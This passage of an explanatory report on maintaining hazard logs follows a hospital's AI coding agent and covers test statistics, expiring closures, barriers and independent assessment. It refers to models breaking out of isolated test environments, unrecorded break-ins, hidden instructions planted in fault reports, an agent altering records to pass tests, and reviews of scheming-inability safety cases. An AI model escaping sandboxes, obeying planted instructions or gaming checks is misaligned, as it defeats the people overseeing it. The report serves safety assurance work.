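| Duplicate | The agent gains a route that the remaining entry doesn't cover | An entry about scripts that people release replaces one about the agent, which can now run scripts itself |
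| Transferred | The party that took over the hazard changes its part | The developer loosens a filter that it had agreed to run |

For an AI model, "not credible" usually means that the model can't do something. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to justifying the safety of advanced AI, calls this an inability argument. Its other arguments rely on control measures, on the model behaving well although it could do harm, and on assurances from credible AI advisers. The guide puts inability first and the others in that order as models become more powerful, so inability is the first argument to fail.

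Developers themselves speed up these shifts in capability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. The reviewers point out that some of these abilities make a product more useful, so the company will be working to add them. They want the argument to include the observations that would invalidate it. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included scaffolds, memory and tools, so it's unclear whether a new scaffold would invalidate the argument.

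A new scaffold can weaken an inability claim even if the agent still fails every test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) describes a dangerous task with four steps. An evaluator starts the agent at each step ten times, and it fails all 40 attempts. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports a claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports the claim for only 10 attempts. An update that gives the agent a memory could therefore invalidate a closure even though nobody has seen the agent complete any of the steps. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the tests, and the tests can't check that assumption.

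A risk that was accepted at one time can become unacceptable even if the product stays the same. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, lists new tasks, new users and new authority among the changes after which a claim can lapse without an obvious failure.

### What 300 clean tests support

As the assessor calculated before the July closure, 300 clean test repairs put a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate, provided that the tests were independent and resembled the real work. When no test fails, dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick approximation of this limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this kind of bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and calculates that ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 clean tests, one fewer than the hospital ran.

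If the hospital opens the agent to all its departments, at 1,000 tasks a day, a rate of 1% would mean 10 unwanted changes a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't rule out ten. To support a claim of no more than one a month, the hospital would have to show a rate below one in 30,000, which takes about 90,000 tests with no unwanted changes. For this reason, *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, advises choosing the tolerable rate before testing. Someone who looks at the results first can always find a rate that the results support.

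The calculation also fails if the tests aren't independent. Suppose the hospital made its 300 tests by rewording 30 fault reports ten times each. If the agent handles every version of a report the same way, the hospital has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit is 9.5%. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 dependent responses can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

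A new scaffold weakens the evidence further. Kaur stresses that a measured failure rate depends on the model, the elicitation, the scoring rule, the threat being considered and the choice of tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that one scaffold changed scores for resisting flattery by −16.8 to +18.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Even the direction of the change was hard to predict, so the hospital can't get a limit for scaffold 1.9 by adding a small margin to the 1% limit from version 1.8. The old tests are a reason to expect few failures, but they no longer set an upper limit on the failure rate.

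If only the weights change, the hospital may be able to keep some of its old test results. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replays recorded runs to find where a changed agent would act differently. Suppose the October weights take the same steps as before in 240 of the 300 tests. Those results still count if nothing else has changed. The results of the other 60 are unknown until the hospital reruns them, so the failure rate in the test set could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. If the hospital saved the state of the dummy system at each step, it can restart each of the 60 runs from the point where the agent first acted differently from the recorded run.

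The same paper tested this on two safety checks that refuse a risky command and let the agent try again. A log of 7,200 runs wasn't enough to determine whether either check was good enough, because it didn't include what the agent did after a refusal. Rerunning only the runs that each check would have blocked was enough to decide for both, and took half as many calls to the agent as a live test would have needed.

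How much a single failure matters depends on why the hospital closed the hazard. One failure in 300 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 1% to 1.6%, and the medical director might still accept that risk. But if the hospital closed the hazard because it judged the agent incapable of the hazardous action, one reproducible failure is enough to reopen it.

### Never close it

One answer is to keep a hazard open for as long as the system is in use if closing it would depend on the model being unable to do something. This position was constructed for this report, although *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) comes close to it by arguing that evidence decays and systems need continuous re-certification. The best argument for it is that however many clean tests there are, some untried method might still elicit the ability. An open entry also stays on the safety committee's agenda.

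The main objection to keeping every hazard that depends on a model's behaviour open is that "open" would stop being informative. H73, the log entry covering the kind of fire that destroyed the Nimrod, was among the 40% of hazards that BAE Systems had left open. If an organisation has 120 hazards and 60 depend on a model's behaviour, the committee would see the same 60 open entries every month and could easily miss the one that needs work.

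A hazard labelled "open, no action due" is closed, because "closed" means that no action is due. If the log schedules a new test every three months, which protects people more than the label does, an action is due and the right label is "open".

### Close it for one configuration, until a date

*R-BED* describes limited closure in the most detail. For each piece of evidence, it records the exact configuration, the test conditions, a review date, the events that would invalidate the evidence, and sometimes a firm expiry date. The effect of a change depends on its size and on how much the evidence relies on the changed part.

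| Reliance on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means that someone must repeat the test before anyone uses the evidence for new decisions, though the evidence can still support the existing decision until a deadline. The table shows illustrative defaults that are not based on data. If a record doesn't list what its evidence relies on, any change larger than a patch requires a retest. Permission to use the system must end by the time its supporting evidence expires.

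This reverses the usual burden of proof. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes the same principle in DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools. Under DO-330, a change invalidates the approval unless the applicant shows that it doesn't. In AI governance documents, a conclusion is usually assumed to hold until someone disproves it.

The best argument for limited closure is that the claim can remain true after the system changes. If "Version 3.1 with the weights of 2 April passed 300 tests in scaffold 1.8" was true in July, it is still true in December. The hospital only has to check whether it still uses that configuration.

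That check is also the weak point, because it relies on people finding out about changes and judging their size. If a supplier labels a change to the weights a patch, the table requires only a review, even of evidence that relies critically on the model. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows that a routine release can change behaviour in ways its developer's tests miss.

Small changes can also add up, and *R-BED* leaves this to each organisation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests comparing each new configuration with the previous one, which is much easier than proving safety from scratch. But if the hospital accepts any version whose failure rate is at most 10% higher than the last one's, the rate could triple after 12 updates (1.1^12 ≈ 3.1). It should also compare each version with the one it first approved. An expiry date helps because it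 prompts a review even if nobody has noticed a change.

### How long a margin lasts

*The AI Evaluability Gap* proposes timing re-certifications by the measured rate at which evidence decays rather than by the calendar. For a claim that a model lacks an ability, the hospital can estimate an expiry date from a margin and a growth rate.

H-07 needs this because its strongest ground is weaker than it looked in July. The hospital had relied on the agent's lack of write access to hold however capable the model was. But the permissions stop the agent only if it can't break through them, and OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated test environment that same month. Suppose an outside tester estimates that an expert would need eight hours to get from the agent's account into the live database. Suppose also that the longest similar break-in the agent completed, over many attempts, would take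 an expert two hours, which leaves a fourfold margin.

The time until the margin runs out is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the margin. If the ability doubles every 4 months, a fourfold margin lasts 4 × log₂ 4 = 8 months. A test on 16 November would therefore support the closure until 16 July at the latest.

This date assumes steady growth and a doubling time that applies to the system the hospital uses. The published doubling time of about four months comes from comparing successive models, so it is a reasonable guide only if the hospital keeps accepting new ones. If the weights stay the same, the ability will probably grow more slowly, but a new scaffold could suddenly raise it a lot.

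The tester must also have drawn out the agent's full ability. If better elicitation would have doubled the result, the real margin is twofold and lasts 4 months. If the error were sevenfold, as large as the effect of AISI's bigger token budget, the margin would have run out before the hospital closed the entry.

The barrier has to stay as strong as it was on the day of the test. If someone publishes a tool that breaks into this database in an hour, the eight-hour estimate no longer applies. Finally, the two-hour figure must be the longest task the agent has ever completed, not the length of task it completes 80% of the time. An agent that usually succeeds at two-hour tasks will sometimes succeed at eight-hour ones, and even occasional break-ins are a hazard.

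Developers also use margins, but they rarely attach dates to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's plan to test more often, or change its alert thresholds, if progress suggests that its "safety buffer is no longer adequate". The assessment gives the company only 25% for explaining how it accounts for improvements after training, and calls for details of the methods and forecasts behind the buffer.

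### Close it only behind a barrier

Another answer is to close the hazard only if something outside the model prevents the accident, whatever the model does. *R-BED* requires part of this. If tests have refuted or failed to settle a claim about a severe harm, the operator may use the system only with a proven control that works outside the model and blocks that route to harm. Giving the agent only 5% of the repairs wouldn't qualify, because it would make the harm rarer without blocking the route. The stricter rule, that nothing else can ever justify closure, is a construction that goes beyond *R-BED*.

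The best argument for barriers, as for account permissions in July, is that nobody has to predict how the agent will behave. The barrier still needs testing. *R-BED* distinguishes a control that exists, one whose design someone has reviewed, one whose effect someone has measured, and one whose measurements an independent party has verified. In March, the hospital's only evidence that the live database refuses the agent's commands was that it had refused one.

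The main objection to the strict rule is that most useful systems need a gap in the barrier. The hospital's agent writes scripts that engineers release, so under the rule this part of H-07 could close only if the agent stopped writing scripts. A human reviewer isn't a barrier the way a missing password is. *R-BED* credits human oversight only if the reviewer has the power to block the action and someone has measured the oversight by planting errors at a realistic workload.

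Barriers can also weaken without any part of them failing. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) models a typical AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software, and examines how normal variation in everyday work could erode its safeguards. Managers grant exceptions to permissions, and the exceptions accumulate. Staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The number of code changes grows, but the number of reviewers doesn't. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressures drive all of them, and each one reduces protection.

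Suppose three independent checks each miss 5% of harmful changes, so one in 8,000 gets past all three. If each check worsens until it misses 15%, about one in 300 gets past all three, which is 27 times as many. The increase is hard to notice by looking at any one check, because each still catches 85%.

Carlucci and colleagues describe two other problems that apply to H-07. When a company replaces a model overnight, the monitoring is still set up for the old one. Reviewers who read the agent's explanation alongside its code tend to check whether the two match, rather than judge the code independently. They worked from public documents and haven't confirmed that any of these patterns occur in practice, but they suggest measures that could reveal the patterns, such as the number and age of permission exceptions and the quality of a sample of reviews.

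### Define it by the outcome

The hospital could avoid some of the difficulty by recording the hazard as "live pharmacy records change without approval" instead of "the agent can write a script that damages live data". A new ability would then become a new cause under the existing entry, whereas the script wording seems to require a new entry for each new ability.

Carlucci and colleagues come closest to this view. They define hazards as states of the whole system, including one in which the safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. The resulting requirement is to detect a mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model, so no one has to predict which ability will grow. The rule that each new ability enters the log as a cause is extrapolated from their approach.

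The best argument for an outcome-based entry is that its links still apply when the model changes. When scaffold 1.9 let the agent use an engineer's account, the hospital could have added this as a fifth cause to an entry already linked to the accidents, the alarm and the backups. Outcomes also change slowly, and a patient can receive a fatal dose in 2036 in much the same way as today.

The objection to broad entries is that they can hide a lack of knowledge. An entry called "live records change without approval" looks complete even if nobody has considered hidden instructions in fault reports. A search that starts from the model's abilities is better at finding such causes. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) index hazards by the system's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings let it do, then trace how each could lead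 to harm. The hospital can search for hazards this way and still file them by outcome.

If a broad entry covers four causes and one is uncontrolled, closing it would be wrong, but leaving it open would hide the work on the other three. Giving each cause its own status solves this but makes the log longer.

### Changes approved in advance

American regulators already let the makers of medical AI plan for some changes. A manufacturer normally needs a new Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024 on AI software, the plan describes each intended change, explains how the manufacturer will make and test it, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises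 the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans, and plans to retrain it on images from two more brands of scanner. The plan might require the new version to find at least 92% of the bleeds in 1,000 scans not used to develop it, and at least 90% for each brand. If the new version finds only 87% for one brand, the company records the failure and doesn't release that version. The company and the FDA agreed on these limits before the test, so the company can't lower them afterward to release a version that failed.

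The plan works because the device has a narrow purpose and a measurable result. The FDA expects the changes to be specific enough to verify, and the device has to keep its intended use, so the company couldn't use the plan to add tumour detection. Nobody can write a comparable plan for everything people do with a general-purpose model, but a hospital could write one for its coding agent. The hospital might approve in advance any scaffold update that adds no tools or permissions, provided 300 test repairs are clean and the live database still rejects the agent's commands.

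Repeated use makes such a plan less reliable. A version with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing 300 tests. If the supplier released 12 such versions in a year, there would be a 46% chance that at least one passed. A more basic limit is that a plan covers only changes that someone chooses to make. If an outsider finds a better way to draw out an unchanged model's abilities, there is no update to test, so the closure still needs an expiry date and someone to watch for new methods.

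### What the answers cost

In the earlier example, tracing changes through 120 entries was already a part-time job, and expiry dates add renewals. If all 120 closures expired every 90 days, the organisation would have about 480 renewals a year. If only the 20 hazards that could kill someone expired that often and the rest lasted a year, there would be about 180. *R-BED* suggests similar limits of 90, 180 and 365 days, depending on severity and the quality of the controls. When there isn't enough staff for all the checks, it calls for listing the unchecked items for the governance committee instead of lowering their priority.

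*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) proposes highlighting some effects of a change automatically, but that doesn't reduce the work of repeating 300 repairs and reading the results. If renewals take too much time, people will start signing them without repeating anything. A closure renewed that way is worse than an expired one because it looks current.

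The committee has to spend time reading past entries that never close, even if they need no work. It helps to list the hazards that need action separately from those that only need watching.

The greatest danger is that people will treat closed hazards as evidence that the system is safe. If a manager reports that 118 of 120 hazards are closed, a director may conclude that the system is 98% safe, when the figure only measures how much paperwork is finished. *R-BED* tries to prevent this by keeping the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the decision to use the system in separate records. It also acknowledges that a record can satisfy all its rules and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

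A closure record should include the number of tests, how they were chosen and what counted as a failure, even when the result is zero. A reader who sees only "0%" can't know how many attempts were made. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares near-zero results that AI developers have published. One Anthropic result is based on 30 attempts per task, while a Gemini report counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 5 to 30 attempts.

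### H-07 closed again

The hospital combines three of the answers. It describes H-07 by its outcome and gives each cause a status, so one unsolved cause can stay open. It relies on the barrier for direct access to the data. It gives the closure an expiry date because the scripts have no such barrier and the barrier may not last. It rejects never closing, because the committee needs to see which causes still need work.

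The outside tester's date for the barrier was 16 July. The hospital halves the margin in case the tester missed something, which brings the date forward to 16 March. It also repeats the 300 test repairs with the October weights, using 300 different fault reports. None of these runs changes anything outside the assigned repair.

Next it tests the engineers by hiding 59 harmful scripts among the normal ones over several weeks. They catch all 59, so by the same calculation as before, they miss at most about 5% of harmful scripts. If at most 1% of the 200 weekly repairs are harmful, the agent writes at most two harmful scripts a week, and at most about one every ten weeks gets past the engineers. Each limit has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. The result assumes that the agent's own harmful scripts are no harder to spot than the planted ones. To make the review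 more independent, engineers now read each script before they see the agent's explanation.

While preparing the record, the head of pharmacy software notices that none of the test reports contained hidden instructions, so the July closure had covered that cause without evidence.

| Field | Closure record for H-07, 1 December |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Live pharmacy records change without approval through the work of the AI coding agent |
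| Status | C-11 (password), C-12 (scripts) and C-13 (altering records to pass a test): closed until 16 March. C-14 (hidden instructions): open |
| Configuration | Model version 3.1 with the weights of 14 October; scaffold version 1.8, with automatic updates off; two hours of computing per repair; the agent's own account; tools as in the entry; safeguards M-21 to M-25 |
| Use | Repairs to the pharmacy's ordering software, up to 200 a week |
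| Direct access to live data (C-11, C-13): controlled | The database refused the agent's commands on 16 November. An expert would need about eight hours to get in; the agent's longest success was a two-hour task |
| Scripts (C-12, C-13): risk accepted | No unwanted change in 300 new tests; engineers caught 59 of 59 planted scripts. At most one harmful script every ten weeks reaches live data, with at least 90% confidence. The alarm and the backups remain as further protection |
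| Hidden instructions (C-14): open | Engineers rewrite outside fault reports before the agent reads them. The head of pharmacy software is to finish tests with hidden instructions by 15 January |
| Not claimed | That the agent cannot write a harmful script, or that these figures hold for another configuration or for heavier use |
| Reopen at once if | The weights, instructions, scaffold, tools, accounts or computing budget change; use exceeds 200 repairs a week or spreads to other software; the agent's work changes a live record without approval; an engineer misses a planted script; someone publishes a better way to elicit break-ins from this model |
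| Owners | The head of pharmacy software watches for these events and starts the retests by 1 February. The infrastructure manager can stop the agent at any time |
| Decision | The medical director accepted the risk for this configuration and level of use; the chief pharmacist agreed |

The three closed causes reopen on 16 March unless someone has repeated the tests. The hospital has to produce new evidence before then if it wants to keep using the agent.

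## Does a well-kept log show that the hazards have been found?

By December, H-07 has a dated closure record, evidence for each claim and people watching for events that would reopen it. A director who reads the entry may infer that staff this careful have probably found the hospital's other hazards too. The argument is that competent people searched systematically and wrote down everything they found, and that new entries have nearly stopped, which would be surprising if many hazards were still missing.

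A well-kept log does not show that the hazards have been found, because good records can't make up for a narrow search. When the hospital closed H-07 in July, every measure had an owner and evidence, but nobody had listed the possibility that the agent could gain write access through an engineer's borrowed account, as it did in September. A badly kept log is still a bad sign. NASA's software engineering handbook lists missing or incomplete hazard documentation and tracing among the root causes of missed software hazards, along with incomplete analysis of the whole system and poor cooperation between engineering disciplines.

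### Four figures from the log's history

The journal dates every change to the log, so a reader can calculate four figures that seem relevant to whether the log is missing hazards.

| Figure | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| New entries per month | If the effort is steady, this way of searching finds fewer new hazards than before | Other ways of searching would also find few |
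| How people found each hazard | The team's own analysis finds hazards before users or accidents reveal them | Few hazards remain that nobody has met |
| Share of closed entries that someone reopened | Somebody rechecks closures | The closures are sound, since a share near zero also fits a team that never looks |
| Time from discovery to entry | Staff promptly write up what they learn | Staff notice or report most of what goes wrong |

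Suppose a hospital adds 12 new entries to its log in spring after 300 hours of searching, and 3 in autumn after 30 hours. Although the number of new entries fell, the rate rose from 4 per 100 hours to 10, so there were probably plenty left to find. Readers can't work this out unless the log also records the hours, the methods and the searches that found nothing. Some researchers hold the search effort constant. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests models with program-generated prompts, counts unique confirmed weaknesses per unit of time under a fixed number of queries. It also measures how far each weakness is from known attacks.

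The kind of search matters as much as the hours spent searching. By Kaur's calculation, finding nothing is evidence of safety only if the search was more likely to find something in a risky model than in an acceptable one. Suppose a search succeeds 90% of the time against a high-risk model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is high-risk fall by a factor of nine. Suppose instead that 520 standard prompts are used to tell a harm that occurs once in 1,000 answers from one that occurs once in 2,000. If all the answers are harmless, the odds of the higher rate fall by only 23%.

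Reopened entries need to be sorted by cause, because only some causes cast doubt on the original search. H-07 was reopened in September because the scaffold had changed and in November because the weights had changed, and neither change is evidence that the hospital searched badly in June. The discovery that no test had covered hidden instructions does cast doubt on the June search, because that gap already existed at the July closure.

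The time from discovery to entry doesn't include the time a problem went unnoticed. Anthropic's staff found the fourth break-in by one of its models in August, though it had happened in January. If they had logged it the next day, this measure would have shown a delay of one day. Recording the date of the event as well would show the seven months before discovery.

### The chance that the next report is new

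Suppose the hospital's staff have filed 60 reports of trouble with the agent, and each report shows one hazard. Some hazards appear many times, but nine appear in only one report. If we estimate the probability of each hazard appearing in the next report as its share of the 60 reports, the shares add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for hazards that nobody has met yet. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) compares the problem to drawing coloured balls from an urn and asking how likely the next ball is to have a new colour.

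The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next report will show a new hazard. It divides the number of hazards reported exactly once by the total number of reports. With nine such hazards in 60 reports, the estimate is 9 ÷ 60, or 15%. This works because a report picked at random from the 60 has a 9 in 60 chance of showing a hazard that appears in none of the other 59. The next report will be compared with 60 others instead of 59, so its chance of showing a new hazard is about the same.

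The 15% estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 60 reports. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with a simpler 95% upper limit, which adds about 65 percentage points to any estimate from 60 reports. By that limit, the true chance of a new hazard could be as high as 80%. The limit is loose because its width depends only on the number of reports.

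The estimate also depends on how finely the log divides hazards. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, applied the same idea to recordings from motion sensors that people wore during 14 activities. When they also divided the recordings by sensor tilt and movement intensity, the 14 categories became 78, and the estimated share of poorly covered situations rose even though the data were the same.

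The hospital has this problem because in December it redefined H-07 by its outcome, so each new way of altering live records counts as a cause of one hazard. If four of the nine hazards that appeared once were ways of altering live records, merging them would lower the estimate from 15% to about 8% without anyone finding or fixing anything. Merging is otherwise reasonable, and Abbott Risk Consulting advises projects with long lists to check whether they have entered several causes of one hazard separately. But the hospital should count causes for this estimate.

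The 15% figure doesn't measure harm either. The next new hazard could be as minor as a misspelt label or as serious as a fatal dose, and a hazard that arises only through a rare coincidence may not appear in 60,000 reports. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each situation by its consequences, but this requires someone to list the situations and judge them in advance.

### What a new version does to the estimate

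The calculation treats the reports as independent draws from a source that doesn't change. If 21 of the 60 reports came from one night and all describe the same fault, they are one event. Counting them once leaves 40 reports and adds that fault to the hazards reported only once, so the estimate becomes 10 ÷ 40, or 25%.

The source of the reports is unchanged only if the agent, its work and the way people look for trouble all stay the same. The 60 reports all came from scaffold 1.8, so they could not have included the agent writing to live data through an engineer's account. Scaffold 1.9 made this possible overnight, and so changed the source.

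The search for hazards changes too, even if the hospital repeats the same tests. Those tests exercise the tools the agent had before, so they now cover a smaller share of what it can do. Staff who know a version is new may also watch it more closely and report things they would have ignored a month earlier. A change of model version has the same two effects, since new weights can bring behaviour that the old tests weren't designed to find.

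In a stable system, the chance of meeting an unseen type of failure can only fall as testers see more types, so past sessions are informative about future ones. Li and colleagues write that the problem would be "hopeless" if that chance could change arbitrarily from one session to the next.

Managers tend to recalculate the estimate as reports come in and stop testing when it looks good, which makes them more likely to stop after a lucky run. Li and colleagues' method stays valid however often testers check. It works like a gambler betting that the chance of a session revealing a new type of failure is below a limit, say 10%. At the highest stake, each session without a new type multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1, and each session with one cuts it to a tenth. If the chance were 10% or more, the gambler could not expect to make money, so once the money has grown twentyfold, testers can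 stop with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%. At this stake, one new type cancels the gains from about 24 sessions without one. The full method averages over many stakes and starting points.

Li and colleagues tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model and a clustering program had sorted the failures into 538 types. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of an unseen type was below 10%. At 200 repairs a week, the hospital would have needed about 15 weeks to collect that many, so a count begun on 3 July would have ended in mid-October. By then, scaffold 1.9 had been introduced and retired, and the developer had replaced the weights. Even after that count, a 10% limit would allow for up to 20 repairs a week with an unseen type of failure.

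Using a cheap automatic judge cut the number of sessions that needed a reliable label to 896 but raised the total to 8,943. For a system that changes every few weeks, the extra sessions outweigh the saving in labels. Li and colleagues' method can also correct for testing on a different mix of tasks if testers know how the mix differs. The correction doesn't help with a new scaffold, which changes what the agent does with the same task.

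The hospital can keep the old list of hazards after an update, but it has to start a new count of reports. If 6 of the first 20 reports about the new version show hazards that aren't in the log, the log covers roughly 70% of what staff now report. With so few reports, the share it misses could be from about 15% to 52%.

### Complete by what criterion?

Safety engineers disagree about whether a hazard analysis can be complete. Ladkin (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, finds it odd that people call completeness impossible, since analysis teams spend much of their time discussing completeness. He advises teams to state an objective criterion, show that they have found every hazard that meets it, and then ask what the criterion leaves out. His own team lists all the objects in a system, their properties and the relations between them, and looks for every hazard it can express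 in those terms.

The hospital could list three direct actions the agent might take (read, change or delete) and five things it might act on (live records, backups, scripts, activity logs and its own settings). After examining all 15 combinations, the hospital could truthfully claim that its list of direct actions is complete. The list would still leave out what the agent might do through people, such as writing an explanation that persuades an engineer to approve a bad script. It would also become incomplete when an update gives the agent something else to act on, such as an email account.

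Ladkin gives an example of how hard it is, even for experts, to do a complete hazard analysis. Daniel Jackson used formal analysis to show that an example hazard analysis in a book by Nancy Leveson, a leading safety engineer, was incomplete. Jan Sanders then applied the method of Ladkin's team to the same example and found features that Jackson had also missed.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review led from Oxford, concludes that existing techniques capture the unknown risks of the most advanced AI poorly. Engineers developed many of these techniques for bounded systems that behave predictably. In a hazard and operability study, for example, a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each parameter of a design. "More" applied to the pressure in a pipe suggests that the pipe could burst. A team can work through a chemical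 plant this way because the design has a finite list of parameters, but no such list exists for everything a general-purpose model might do.

Published lists of AI risks can reduce blind spots, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that they may also give a misleading sense of completeness. Databases of AI incidents depend largely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe, and they can't contain anything that hasn't happened yet. Ziosi and colleagues also find that many developers' safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and consider its tools and setting less systematically, though these were the source of the hospital's trouble in September. They list how to search for unprecedented events as an open problem and deliberately propose no solution.

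### A list that others can check

An incomplete log can still be useful, because outsiders can see what is missing from it. A pharmacist who reads a supplier's list of 40 hazards may notice that none of them concerns what the wards do while the ordering system is down for a repair. She would have nothing to examine if the supplier said only that it had assessed the risks.

Analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated, according to Taylor's *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, a study of how complete a risk analysis was during the construction and operation of a chemical plant. A log could include a page of known gaps, such as "We have not examined repairs during a power cut." Ziosi and colleagues want a record of risks to include the scope, the assumptions, the search methods and each dated change. With this information,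 the pharmacist can tell whether the team missed a hazard or decided that it was outside the system.

The strongest objection to relying on a log to expose missing hazards is that somebody with the right knowledge has to read it, and few outsiders ever see one. Suppliers have good reasons to withhold details that would help an attacker, but they could publish the hazard titles, the scope and the methods. Publication would still not reveal a hazard that no reader has thought of.

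### Reasons to write less

The Ministry of Defence gives possible legal proceedings as a reason to keep the log complete, but they could also tempt a company to write less. If an engineer logs a danger in March and nobody has acted on it by June, the entry could be damaging in court. Leaving it out is risky too, because an email may show that the engineer knew. The journal and the ministry's rule against deleting hazards make it hard to remove an entry quietly, but neither helps if nobody writes the entry.

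Reopening an entry can look like failure because it suggests that a colleague was wrong, makes work for several people and lowers the number of closed hazards in the next report to the director. A better figure to report would be the number of days between a change and the review of the entries it affects, which falls when people reopen hazards promptly. It also helps if the person who notices a problem can reopen the entry without asking the person who closed it, as the infrastructure manager did at the hospital.

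Developers have another reason to leave things out of the log, because the company that keeps it usually wants to release the product. When a test produces odd behaviour, someone has to decide whether it is a new hazard, a variant of an old one or nothing to worry about. Any of these answers may be defensible, but in the week before a release people will tend to choose one that lets the release go ahead. A company can also keep an accurate log but withhold the bad news from its customer, as the Nimrod inquiry found BAE Systems had done.

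### What an independent assessor adds

Railway and defence engineers partly address this problem by bringing in an assessor who had no part in the work. Abbott Risk Consulting advises assessors to interview staff, watch people work and repeat parts of the safety analysis. For a system already in use, it also advises them to search the operating data for unidentified hazards, wrongly classified risks, unmet requirements and changes in how people use the system.

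The assessor's own search can also be used to estimate how many hazards both parties have missed. Suppose the hospital has listed 30 hazards, and the assessor independently lists 20, of which 15 are also on the hospital's list. The hospital has found 75% of the assessor's hazards. If it has found the same share of all hazards, there are about 40. The two lists together contain 35, so about five are on neither. The true number is probably higher, because both parties tend to find the obvious hazards. The estimate also requires the assessor to write a list before reading the hospital's, but the railway handbook has assessors begin by getting to know the log.

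The handbook's rules on independence deal with the incentive to approve a release. An outside firm's pay should not depend on a favourable verdict. For systems that need the two strictest safety integrity levels, the handbook recommends an assessor from another organisation, under contract to the buyer instead of the supplier. For less critical systems, the assessor may work for the supplier but must not report to the project manager or that manager's immediate superior.

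Outside scrutiny can help before the outsider has read anything, as when Anthropic's staff came across the January break-in while collecting transcripts for METR.

Independent assessment has limits. The assessor's contract normally requires secrecy, so if the assessor finds a hazard missing from a supplier's log, the supplier's other customers may never hear of it. Under the handbook, when experts are scarce, a competent assessor with weaker independence is preferable to an independent one who doesn't know enough. This could matter for AI models, because many of the people best at drawing out hidden abilities may well work for the developers. Independent advisers can also fail, as QinetiQ did when it signed off the Nimrod safety case.

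Assessors can build on an earlier assessment unless a design change or new knowledge has invalidated it. On a railway this avoids a lot of repeated work. At the hospital, the developer replaced the weights without notice, so the assessor would first have to find out whether version 3.1 is still the model that the last assessor examined.
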